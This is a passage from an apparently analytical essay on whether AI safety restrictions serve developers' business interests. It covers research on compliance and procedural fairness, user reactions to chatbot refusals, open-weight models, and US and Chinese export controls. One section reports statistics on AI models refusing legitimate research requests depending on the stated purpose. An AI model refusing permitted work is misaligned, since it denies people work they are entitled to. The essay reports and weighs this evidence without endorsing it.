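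The experiment should also vary what the company stands to gain. Among participants who read about the developer's endorsement, some would learn that the rule exempts its smaller competitors, and others that it would cost those competitors more than they could afford. If support fell only in the second case, people would be reacting to the rule's likely effect on competition. If it fell equally in both, the company's name alone would be enough to put them off. Either result would be useful to critics and defenders of a restriction, since a company can change the terms of a proposal much more easily than its reputation.

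The researchers would still need to find out whether suspicion spreads from one rule to another, as Dean Ball's criticism of the hidden limit on Fable 5 implied. An older German study gives some reason to expect that people's views of one rule are connected to their views of regulation in general. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023. Support for legal requirements on AI was strongly linked to people's politics and their opinions of the EU's planned AI rules. The survey cannot show whether disliking the EU's plan made people oppose regulation or the other way round.

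To test this, the researchers could ask every participant about a second AI safety rule that no company had endorsed. If people who had first read about a company's self-serving proposal supported the second rule as much as everyone else did, they would be judging each rule separately, as a careful critic should. If they supported it less, that would be direct evidence that suspecting capture in one case turns people against safety rules in general.

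## Whether people comply with restrictions they think unfair

Most Americans who suspect AI companies of proposing rules for their own benefit still tell pollsters they want safety rules. Obeying a rule that gets in one's own way is harder than supporting rules in a poll. Compliance means doing what a restriction requires, whatever one thinks of it. For example, a user drops a request after a refusal, or a security researcher uses a vetted account only for the work she declared.

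The economist Albert Hirschman described the main alternatives in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about what people do when a company or other organisation they rely on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and gives complaints time to work. People facing AI restrictions can also evade them, continuing to use the service while getting around the rule, for instance by giving a false identity.

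Evasion is the only one of these responses that breaks the rule. A restriction can fail to prevent anything even when everyone complies with it, because people can switch to a tool it does not cover. For example, a programmer who dislikes OpenAI's safeguards and moves to an open-weight model has not violated anything, but the safeguards no longer affect what she does.

Whether people think a restriction is fair matters more for some restrictions than for others. A classifier that blocks a request works whether or not people approve of it, while a ban on lending a vetted account to a colleague depends much more on people's willingness to obey.

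### Why people obey rules

Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, contrast two explanations of obedience. Under deterrence, people obey because they expect to be caught and punished if they don't. Deterrence works well where an authority can easily watch people, as on an aeroplane where smoking is banned, but badly elsewhere. Under self-regulation, people obey even when nobody is watching, because they think the authority has a right to make the rule. Tyler and Mentovich warn that threats can crowd out this sense of obligation, so an authority that relies on surveillance comes to need more of it.

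Tom Tyler, a psychologist at Yale Law School, has argued for decades that people's sense of obligation to obey rules comes largely from procedural fairness. They judge fairness by whether they can give their side, whether the authority applies its rules consistently and explains them, whether it treats them with respect, and whether its motives are good. The gatekeeping charge concerns motives, so if Tyler is right, people who believe that a company restricts AI for its own profit are likely to feel less obliged to follow its rules.

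The evidence fits the theory, but perceived fairness and legitimacy are only weakly linked to compliance. Across 64 studies of police, courts and other legal authorities, with about 112,000 participants, people who saw an authority's procedures as fair also tended to see the authority as legitimate. The average correlation was 0.47, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Compliance with the law had an average correlation of only 0.14 with perceived legitimacy and 0.10 with perceived fairness. If half of all people obeyed a rule and half thought the authority legitimate, a correlation of 0.14 would mean that 57% of those who thought it legitimate obeyed, compared with 43% of the rest.

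Even that gap may have another cause. People who rarely break the law probably have more pleasant dealings with the police, and people who often break it have a reason to think badly of whoever punishes them. Researchers followed the same people over time in only 12 of the 95 samples in those studies. In those 12, legitimacy still predicted compliance, but fairness had no clear separate link to compliance once the analysis controlled for legitimacy. This is consistent with Tyler's theory, in which fairness leads to obedience through legitimacy. But belief in legitimacy may also come first. Among young men with long records of delinquency, belief in the authorities' legitimacy at 18 predicted how fair they thought the authorities were at 19, while perceived fairness at 18 did not predict later belief in legitimacy.

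Nagin and Telep (2020) revisited this research in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, after an earlier review had found strong correlations but no established causal link. Newer studies offered some encouraging evidence that training can change police officers' attitudes, but Nagin and Telep reached a similar conclusion about crime. They value fair treatment for its own sake and expect it to have only modest effects on obedience. David Thacher agrees in *The Limits of Procedural Justice* that three decades of research have produced little evidence that deliberate efforts to make policing fairer make the public much more cooperative. Posch disagrees, arguing in a doctoral thesis that a randomised trial in Scotland and five further experiments support Tyler's causal claim. However, the five experiments used online volunteers, and online experiments are poorly suited to observing whether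 people later obey the law.

Weisburd et al. (2022) measured crime itself in a randomised trial in which some police officers patrolling high-crime areas received training in procedural fairness. They treated people more fairly than officers in the comparison areas and made many fewer arrests. Recorded crime fell by 14% relative to the comparison areas. Residents were less likely to think that the police harassed people, but their belief in the legitimacy of the police did not clearly change.

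So behaviour improved without a detectable change in the belief that was supposed to improve it. The household surveys may have missed a small change or the people who commit the crimes. Fair treatment may also work largely independently of legitimacy. An AI developer could therefore reduce rule-breaking by treating users better, even if surveys of perceived legitimacy stay flat. Better survey results would not prove that anyone behaves differently.

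### Rule-breakers on social media

Social media companies enforce their rules much as AI developers do, with automated detection, notices and account suspensions. In *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022) surveyed people whom Twitter had recently required to delete a post for being hateful or abusive or for promoting self-harm. Of those surveyed, 22% broke the rules again within 90 days.

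People who thought the process had been fair were slightly less likely to reoffend, even after accounting for their earlier violations. The link was about half as strong as the one between past and future violations, and the statistical model explained only 3% of the variation in reoffending. Fewer than 6% of the people who saw the invitation began the survey, so the angriest users may be missing. The survey also cannot show that perceived fairness caused the difference.

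About a third of respondents said they had thought the post was appropriate, and only 1.6% said they had wanted to harm someone, so much of the rule-breaking was not defiance. A quarter thought Twitter had no rules about behaviour or were not sure whether it did, although it had just enforced one against them. Explaining a rule to such people could improve compliance whatever they think of the company. Katsaros and colleagues describe an earlier Facebook experiment in which users randomly chosen to receive information about the rules in the week after a removal went on to break fewer of them. The information probably caused the improvement, but it may have worked by teaching people the rules rather than by making the rules seem fair.

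The effect may be weaker still for AI. In Tyler's theory, people care about fair treatment partly because it signals that they belong to a group and have standing in it. With outsiders, they care more about what they get. A Twitter user posts to an audience she may want to stay part of. Someone alone with a chatbot has no such audience, so getting the answer may matter more to her than how the developer treats her.

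### A simple model of compliance

Deterrence and obligation can both enter one calculation. A person complies when

gain from breaking the rule < expected penalty + felt obligation.

Suppose a consultant could borrow a colleague's vetted account to do a job that is worth an extra $100 to her. The developer has a 10% chance of noticing and closing her own account, which would cost her $600, so the expected penalty is $60. She also respects the rule and would pay $48 to avoid the discomfort of breaking it. She complies because the $100 gain is less than the $108 total of the expected penalty and the discomfort.

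Now suppose she becomes convinced that the developer wrote the rule to favour its business partners, and her sense of obligation falls by half, to $24. The right-hand side drops to $84, which is less than her $100 gain, so she borrows the account.

In another version of the story, she respects the rule as much as she did at first, but someone releases an open-weight model that does the job 80% as well. The model is worth $80 to her and costs $24 to set up, so using it would leave her $56 better off. Borrowing the account would leave her $8 worse off, and going without would leave her where she started, so she downloads the model, which breaks no rule.

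The difference is larger across a population. The table applies the same penalty, obligation and substitute to 1,000 people whose gains from the restricted use are spread evenly between $0 and $120.

| Situation | Break the rule | Use the substitute | Go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Obligation falls by half | 300 | 0 | 700 |
| Substitute appears | 0 | 750 | 250 |
| Both happen | 0 | 750 | 250 |

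When people lose half their sense of obligation, only those who were already fairly close to breaking the rule change their behaviour. The substitute attracts everyone for whom it is worth setting up. It also ends the rule-breaking, because nobody needs to risk an account for something only slightly better than what they can get legally. A developer that counted only violations would see them fall to zero and might think the restriction was working better than before, even though 750 people had found another source of what it was meant to withhold.

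These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how good the substitute is. If the substitute did the job only 20% as well, it would be worth at most $24 to the person with the most to gain, which is no more than it costs. Whether people complied would then depend on their sense of obligation, as before. Legitimacy should therefore matter most while a restricted model is much better than anything people can get elsewhere.

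Obligation is also a single amount in the model, although people can feel obliged to different things. Someone who obeys only out of respect for Anthropic has no reason to hold back when using another company's AI model. Someone who believes attack code could shut down a hospital may refuse to write it with any AI model. Tyler and Mentovich note that smoking restrictions became easier to justify once people recognised that smoke also harms bystanders. Where good alternative AI models are available, convincing people that a danger is real may therefore change more behaviour than giving them a better appeals process.

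### How people react to refusals

The closest research on AI users measures their reactions to refusals rather than their compliance. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to play chatbot users with harmless or harmful motives. A participant might ask for classic jokes either to fill a coffee-table book or to offend people. Each participant rated eight prepared answers. Some were complete. The others were flat refusals, refusals with a reason, refusals that offered related information, or vague general information with no mention that anything was missing. Zheng and colleagues call this last type partial compliance.

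Participants liked every kind of refusal less than a full answer. They rated flat refusals lowest, and were least willing to use the chatbot again after one. Giving a reason helped somewhat, and partial compliance lowered positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The motive participants were playing made very little difference by itself, but whether the chatbot behaved as they expected made a large difference. However, people playing a user with bad intentions reacted worse to a justified refusal than people playing an innocent user did to a mistaken one. A developer that judged its refusals only by user ratings would therefore be relying partly on the opinions of the people it most wanted to stop.

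Some participants may also have disliked partial compliance less because they did not realise that the chatbot was holding back. Its answers were deliberately vague and contained no statement of refusal. Ratings were worse when the chatbot openly declined and offered related information instead. This suggests that candour lowers ratings, although the two kinds of answer also differed in content. Partial compliance also shares the main drawback of the hidden limit on Fable 5, since users cannot contest a restriction they do not notice. Thacher argues that a policing tactic that wins compliance still needs moral scrutiny, and the same applies here.

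Explanations are more honest, but they may lose their effect with repetition. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed each of 599 people in the United States 18 questions with prewritten answers. The assistant refused zero, two or four of the questions, with or without an explanation, depending on the group. Participants rated their satisfaction from one to five.

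| Refusals | Satisfaction without an explanation | Satisfaction with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 18 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 of 18 | 1.24 | 1.41* |

\* The difference from no explanation could be due to chance.

An explanation clearly helped when refusals were rare, but even then people remained dissatisfied. They preferred a false answer to a refusal, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Refusing some questions did not make the assistant's other answers seem more accurate, nor did it make participants less satisfied with them.

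These refusals were about missing knowledge, not safety. The assistant explained that it had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted. An explanation could work better or worse for a safety refusal, because a user may take "I don't know" as a limit of the machine but "I won't tell you" as a judgement of her. The explanations were also brief and repetitive, and a specific reason for each refusal might not have lost its effect so quickly.

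People in the experiment had four of 18 questions refused, or 22%, which is far more than most users of a current model are likely to experience. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, fewer than 5% of sessions were switched to a weaker model. But a biologist whose work kept triggering the classifiers could have met a restriction more often than the people in the experiment did. If the result carries over to safety refusals, the standard notice would do least for the legitimate users who are interrupted most, and fewer false alarms would help them more than a politer message.

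Participants in these two experiments could not switch to another chatbot, complain to the developer or try to evade the refusal. A low rating may predict these behaviors, but many people criticize a product and keep using it.

### Whether restrictions drive customers away

Some businesses buy AI through an intermediary that offers many developers' models. Customers can easily switch models this way, so the intermediaries' records are a good place to look for customers leaving one developer for another. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) covers a year of use of one such service, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Open-weight models handled 31% of the tokens in the week of 1 December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026.

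Use of closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, grew about fifteenfold even as their share fell from 69% to 22%. Total use grew from 5.4 trillion tokens a week to 250 trillion, so use of closed models rose from about 3.7 trillion to 55 trillion. They also still received nearly three quarters of the money that customers spent through OpenRouter. The drop in share therefore doesn't show a mass departure from the companies that impose the restrictions.

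OpenRouter attributes the growth of open-weight models mainly to their lower prices and better performance. Much of the new use comes from agents, programs that call a model many times to finish one task and reread their earlier work. The average request from an agent in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 from a person, so a small difference in price adds up quickly. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports a similar change at Vercel, another intermediary, where open-weight models handled 56% of tokens in August while the average price of a token fell by 23%. Some customers may have switched because they were tired of refusals, but these totals don't distinguish them from customers who wanted a lower bill.

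The suspension of Fable 5 in June is a sharper test because a leading model disappeared overnight. Shen (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that the suspension led businesses and developers around the world to reconsider their dependence on American technology. The Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2, an open model, the day after the suspension, and its founder called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable". The article gives no figures for how many customers switched. One analyst took a rise in Zhipu's share price as proof that the market had recognized the opportunity, but a share price reflects what investors expect customers to do.

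The timing of the wider trend also counts against a large effect. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that in the week ending 22 November, Chinese models led the service for the 30th week in a row. The run therefore began in the week ending 3 May, almost six weeks before the suspension, though the suspension may have helped to prolong it.

Even a clear wave of departures in June would have been hard to interpret. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. Those that left might have wanted a supplier whose products would stay available, and had no view on whether the government had acted fairly. Isolating the effect of perceived unfairness would require comparing restrictions that removed the same ability but that the developer justified differently. Developers could do this by randomly varying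 the notice that comes with a blocked request, then recording who appeals, rewords the request or cancels a subscription. None seems to have published such a comparison.

### Whose compliance depends on legitimacy

An ordinary user who meets a refusal can most easily respond by trying another chatbot, and she needs no opinion about who has the right to decide to do that. The wording and frequency of refusals probably affect her more than the developer's legitimacy does. If a whole service is blocked, she may look for a way around the block, as some Italians apparently did when their country blocked ChatGPT. Leaving can also be worse for her than complaining. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) discusses people who turn to chatbots for emotional support and receive an abrupt safety message, which some of them call "arbitrary". It warns that someone in severe distress may end up isolated and without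 help. The paper is conceptual and does not estimate how often this happens.

Business customers have more to lose from evading restrictions, because they have contracts and reputations to protect. If a restriction gets in their way, they are more likely to negotiate or change supplier. Price, performance and reliability probably decide most of these choices. Legitimacy may still matter to a hospital or a bank that has to explain its choice of supplier to a regulator, but the usage data cannot show whether it does.

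Legitimacy plausibly matters most for researchers. Developers want help from them that no classifier can enforce, such as honest descriptions of their work, private reports of flaws and restraint about publishing dangerous details. A researcher who thinks the rules exist to protect a company's profits could obey every rule and still stop volunteering this help. Researchers are also unusually influential, since journalists quote them and developers hire them.

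Whether AI models refuse to help with an experiment already depends partly on what users say it is for. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested how often five models declined requests for help with experiments, such as training a model to report that it is content. When the user said that the experiment was not for research, Claude's refusal rate rose from 15–17% to 51%, and that of Kimi, a Chinese model, rose from 13–18% to 55%. In the two kinds of experiment that the paper rated most valuable for safety, four of the models never refused and Kimi refused less than 1% of the time. Refusals therefore did little to hinder safety research in these tests, at least where researchers could state their purpose. Relying on a stated purpose is reasonable for low-risk work, but it depends on honesty, and people who think a system is unfair to them may feel less need to be honest with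 it.

A rival developer can gain far more than an individual from breaking a rule. If copying a model's abilities would save the company $50 million, an employee's discomfort with the terms of use is unlikely to stop it. Fairness could still matter, because a company may accept a limit that also binds its competitors but reject one that binds only itself. Nobody seems to have studied how rivals' views of a restriction affect their compliance, and companies that break the terms have good reason not to answer a survey.

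Legitimacy does very little to restrain a determined attacker. Someone willing to shut down a hospital's computers has already set aside a much stronger obligation than any he might feel towards a developer. Whether a restriction stops him depends far more on its technical strength and on whether he can find a substitute than on whether he thinks it fair. Other people's opinions still affect how easily he can act. A colleague who thinks the rules are reasonable is more likely to report him, and innocent users who think so may tolerate the false alarms that a strong safeguard causes.

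## How the charge shapes the politics of open weights

The most capable substitutes for a restricted model are often open-weight models. Many critics of gatekeeping see these models as the remedy, since nobody can cut off a model that people have already copied to their own machines. That argument became harder to make in the United States in 2026, because the best open-weight models were Chinese and members of Congress began to warn that relying on them would put American companies under someone else's control.

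### The case for publishing the weights

Jeremy Howard, the Fast.ai co-founder who criticised the hidden limit on Fable 5, had made the case three years earlier in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most advanced models.

Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A government that insists on such a guarantee has to keep the weights from the public and allow only a narrow service, such as a chatbot. But whoever holds the full model can retrain it, study its inner workings and use it to build a better one. If AI becomes extremely powerful, the few companies with this access will have an enormous advantage over their customers, their rivals and the officials who are supposed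 to supervise them. Licensing makes this worse, in his view, because there is much to gain from capturing a board that decides who may build the technology. The white paper had acknowledged such objections but concluded that governments should act anyway.

Publishing the weights gives everyone the full model, and no later owner or government can take it back, a point Howard leaves mostly implicit. The events of June 2026 made this permanence more attractive. The Stimson Center argued that the export-control directive had shown other countries that the United States could withhold its models at will, and that those countries might turn to Chinese models instead.

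### How much protection publication gives

Concentrated control can do harm even when the people in control mean well. Anthropic cut off Fable 5 for users everywhere in response to a single government letter, though very few of those users had given cause for concern. Someone running a downloaded model would have kept access to it.

Howard also argues that licensing would lock powerful AI inside a few companies, and that controls would fail because people can copy weights so easily. These claims seem to conflict, but he answers that the copies would reach the wrong people. Criminals could bribe or blackmail an employee, and a large company could spend the $100 million or so that training a leading model cost in 2023, while the public would go without. That is plausible, but a restriction can be useful without stopping every thief, because stealing weights takes skill, time and a willingness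 to commit a serious crime, while downloading them takes none of these.

Open weights also give most people only limited independence. Govrin reports in *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model would take up 1.4 terabytes, about 44 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte laptop. Most people who use it must therefore rent access from a company with suitable machines. They still benefit because many companies can host the same model and compete on price and rules, but they depend on those companies and do not control the model themselves.

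Training such a model is further out of reach. In Windows On Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), the author worries that concentration of power could be the "default path", because more capable AI has so far required ever more computing power, data and electricity. If so, the supply of open models depends on a handful of organisations that can afford to train them and choose to give them away. These organisations can stop releasing new models, though they can't withdraw those already published. Meta, long the best-known American publisher of open weights, judged one of its models unsuitable for open release in its current form, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. If a publisher withheld its next model, users would still have the old one, but it would protect them less and less as closed models improved.

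Because release is permanent, developers also can't recall a published model that turns out to be dangerous. In *Beijing's AI Playbook*, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that someone could strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also cited reports that an attacker had breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October using an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacker might have succeeded with other tools. But if the attack did depend on the model, DeepSeek could do nothing about the copies already in circulation, whereas the developer of a closed model could have closed the attacker's account.

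Howard responds to such cases by arguing that far more people will use AI to protect than to attack, and that the law should regulate what people do with models rather than their development. He suggests requiring disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and securing equipment, such as DNA printers, that could make a dangerous design real. These are good ideas whatever one thinks of open weights. They work best against people who obey the law or need equipment that someone can guard, but would do little to stop an anonymous hacker in another country who discloses nothing and needs only a computer.

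The dangers of concentrated power and misuse both grow as AI becomes more powerful. Howard concedes that if AI's progress levels off, some regulatory capture would be a shame but "we can live with it". His case is about a future in which AI is immensely powerful, which is also when a published model could do the most damage. He thought there was time to learn before choosing, and cited a forecast, which now looks far too low, that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%.

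Supporters of open weights also have business motives. In August 2026, American companies signed a letter calling open weights essential to opportunity and competition, and Microsoft (2026) and Nvidia (*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*) both posted it on their websites. Microsoft rents out the computers on which people run open-weight models, so it shares Nvidia's interest in their wider use. A critic who discounts Anthropic's warnings because they serve its business should discount the letter for the same reason.

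### From SB 1047 to the AI Action Plan

California's SB 1047 was an early test of these arguments in a legislature. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the bill covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10²⁶ computing operations to train, as well as modified versions on which someone else had spent at least $10 million. Developers would have had to be able to shut their models down and to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm.

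Many people saw the bill as a threat to open weights. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites it as an example of proposals to limit the distribution of open models. The bill's text posed a smaller threat than that suggests. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) explains that the liability and shutdown duties applied to models that developers "directly control", which excludes a copy downloaded by a stranger. A student who spent $5,000 adapting a published model would have fallen far below the threshold. The burden would have fallen on the company that published the original, which would have had to plan safeguards for a model anyone could retrain. If that had persuaded the company to keep its weights private, the student would have lost access to the model even though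 the law would not have applied to them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) mentions neither regulatory capture nor open models. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. This is almost the reverse of the gatekeeping charge, because the size threshold protected small developers, and a bill that met Newsom's objection could have burdened more of them. He also insisted that "Safety protocols must be adopted."

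The language of corporate power came from the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* quotes him calling the veto a setback for everyone who believes in "oversight of massive corporations". So in 2024 people used the fear of powerful AI companies to argue both for and against a safety law. The industry's opposition may have influenced Newsom, but his stated reasons don't support the idea that the charge of capture defeated the bill. California's later law, SB 53, still kept a size test.

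Five months later, the charge had become US government policy. In *Remarks*, delivered at an international AI summit in Paris, Vance (2025) told other governments that restricting AI's development would "unfairly benefit incumbents". The vice-president promised to keep "big tech, little tech" and everyone else on a level playing field, and not to stifle start-ups and graduate students. His claim about incumbents is an effect claim, and he supported it with the compliance costs that European privacy law imposes on small firms. Those costs are relevant, but they come from a law that applies to far more than AI, and they are weak evidence about the effects of a safety rule that exempts small developers.

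The level playing field was also mainly for Americans. In the same speech, Vance said the administration would ensure that the most powerful AI systems were built in the United States with American chips. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against excessive AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reports that Chinese officials at the summit directed the charge at Washington instead, attacking Western limits on access to AI and presenting open source as a benefit to everyone.

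That July the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) turned the argument into support for open weights. The White House reasoned that start-ups could use such models without depending on a closed provider, that businesses and agencies could keep sensitive data in-house, and that academics needed the weights for rigorous experiments. It also saw "geostrategic value" in open models because they could become standards worldwide. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reports that some officials feared China would benefit from shared American knowledge. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) called the turn to open source a surprise and a possible opportunity for countries like the United Kingdom.

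The charge of regulatory capture had clearly helped make openness respectable in Washington, but it restrained the administration much less once officials were frightened. The administration had warned against favouring incumbents, yet it went on to vet OpenAI's customers and order foreigners off Anthropic's models. The incumbents' existing partners were among the first to regain access.

### The dispute over Chinese models

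By the summer of 2026, the most important open models were Chinese. According to Axios, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot in July of building Kimi by distilling Anthropic's technology. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over "industrial-scale distillation attacks". The House committees later wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using false accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect the outputs of American models.

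Distillation matters to Howard's argument because an open model that depends on copying a closed one does not free anyone from the closed developers, who can make copying harder and leave the open model behind. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes one such attempt by Anthropic, a new safeguard that stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. But copying is unlikely to explain all of the open models' progress. Govrin reports that Kimi K3 overtook Fable 5 on a leaderboard for building the visible parts of websites, which would be hard to do by imitation alone.

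American officials considered several responses and mostly chose mild ones. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reported in July that they were weighing limits on government purchasing and security warnings instead of a ban. In September, Congress took up a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). By mid-October, Zhou notes, the government had still not put the Chinese developers on its trade blacklist over distillation. The Department of Homeland Security then barred DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' computers, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). An agency needs little justification to decide what runs on its own computers, so the authority claim is weak there.

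A proposal that emerged in November would make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials discussed it, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), and hoped the publicity would discourage use. The disclosure would give customers useful information and leave companies free to choose their models, but customers would learn nothing about the faults of American models if the rule applied only to Chinese ones.

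The House committees went furthest in their report of 20 November, where they in effect turned the gatekeeping charge on open weights, with Beijing as the future gatekeeper. They compared Chinese models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. They quoted researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", and noted that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

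The comparison with Huawei only partly holds. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the committees' finding that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on computers in the United States, and that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer. Alibaba cannot turn those copies off, so the permanence of released weights protects Airbnb from Alibaba just as it would protect anyone else from Anthropic. Alibaba can still charge for the next version or withhold it. The committees' worry about hidden behaviour is harder to dismiss, because ordinary tests may miss a model's flaws, and a renamed copy inside another product is difficult to trace. The same worry applies to any model whose training outsiders cannot inspect, including American ones.

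China has begun to restrict access as well. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent the misuse of systems that write malicious software. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposal exempts online access and anything already published. The proposal would ban exports of tools that generate malicious code and limit exports of those that find software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Reuters had reported in July that officials were discussing limits on foreigners' access to China's most advanced models.

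China's stated reason is much like Anthropic's for restricting Mythos, and critics should hold it to the same tests. The ministry published its criteria and allowed a month for comments, which is more than the US government did before its June directive. But the ministry made exporters register some transfers immediately, and few people outside China have any say in the result.

The American rule with the greatest effect on open weights may be one on remote use of chips, which doesn't mention downloading. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. A data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies has needed a licence for its advanced chips since 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times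 that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this overseas access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

Suppose Moonshot now publishes a major model every six months. Its newest model is then three months old on average. With a year between releases, the average age would be six months, so users would fall another three months behind even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. A shop owner in Nairobi could get a worse model because of the rule, and American developers of closed models would face weaker competition. That doesn't prove the government adopted the rule to benefit those developers, since the government has an obvious military reason to slow Chinese AI.

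The rule does follow the advice of lawyers who think export controls can still work if applied at the right points. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish the weights, so export controls have to be applied at a few chokepoints. In August, Just Security, a law and policy journal, published the more sceptical view that export controls may buy time but can't determine who leads in AI once developers around the world are adapting one another's open models.

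### How far open models trail

The value of restricting a closed model depends on how soon people can download an equally capable one. Estimates of this gap differ, partly because some measure it in months and others in test scores. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* put the performance gap at about 15% in early 2026. In the September case, the House committees, relying on an unnamed American developer, reported that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attack programs about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. They concluded that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month lag in computer security.

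Two recent releases came from outside China. In late October, the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters. On 1 December, Amazon released the weights of Ergo, which it offered as an American alternative to Chinese models. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests.

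| Comparison | Source | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best open and closed models, in time | Lambert, cited by the Stimson Center | 6 to 9 months |
| Best open and closed models, in performance | Transformer | About 15% |
| Zhipu's model and Mythos Preview, building attack programs | House Homeland Security Committee | About 5 months |
| Kimi K3 and Fable 5, building websites | Govrin | Kimi K3 slightly ahead |
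| Ergo and Opus 5.5, coding | The Rundown AI | 65% against 85% |

No single figure can show how far open models trail closed ones, because they lead at some tasks and lag badly at others. The comparison with Mythos Preview also starts from the day Anthropic announced the model, which it must have had for some time before that. And the gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every six months, a closed model with a six-month lead can handle tasks twice as long as an open one can. If the length doubles every three months, the same lead means tasks four times as long.

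Many customers don't need the best model. If Ergo costs a tenth as much per attempt as Opus 5.5, and passes 65% of tasks while Opus 5.5 passes 85%, then Ergo costs about 13% as much for each task it passes. That is a good bargain for routine work that a person or program can easily check, but it may not be for a bank defending itself against an attacker with a better model.

### Whether restrictions push people towards open and national models

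Critics of the June directive predicted that it would drive customers and governments away from American AI. The evidence for this is mostly announcements, and much of the change in use began too early for the directive to have caused it. Chinese models already led on the intermediary OpenRouter in early May. American businesses were already adopting them in April, when the House committees opened their investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny reports that by November Airbnb's assistant was handling about 80,000 interactions a day. The committees attribute the adoption of Chinese models to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the frontier, and do not list resentment of safety restrictions as a reason.

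Governments' interest in AI sovereignty also predates the directive. The term usually means a country's ability to develop, use and govern AI on its own terms. In April, Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight* (2026) summarised a paper that described growing demand for AI sovereignty and warned that many countries wanted to define it for themselves. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes its shift from a niche concern to a widely shared priority. The directive gave these governments a vivid example, which may have made them more willing to spend money.

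Spending money on something does not mean that people will use it. Consensus Drift's index of national models lists six that developers built wholly or partly on Mistral's models, including projects in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland. The most recent dated from February 2025, even though European leaders spent much of the following year talking about sovereignty. Mistral's new model may attract more such projects, but Mistral probably began work on it before June, and its release is not evidence that anyone has switched.

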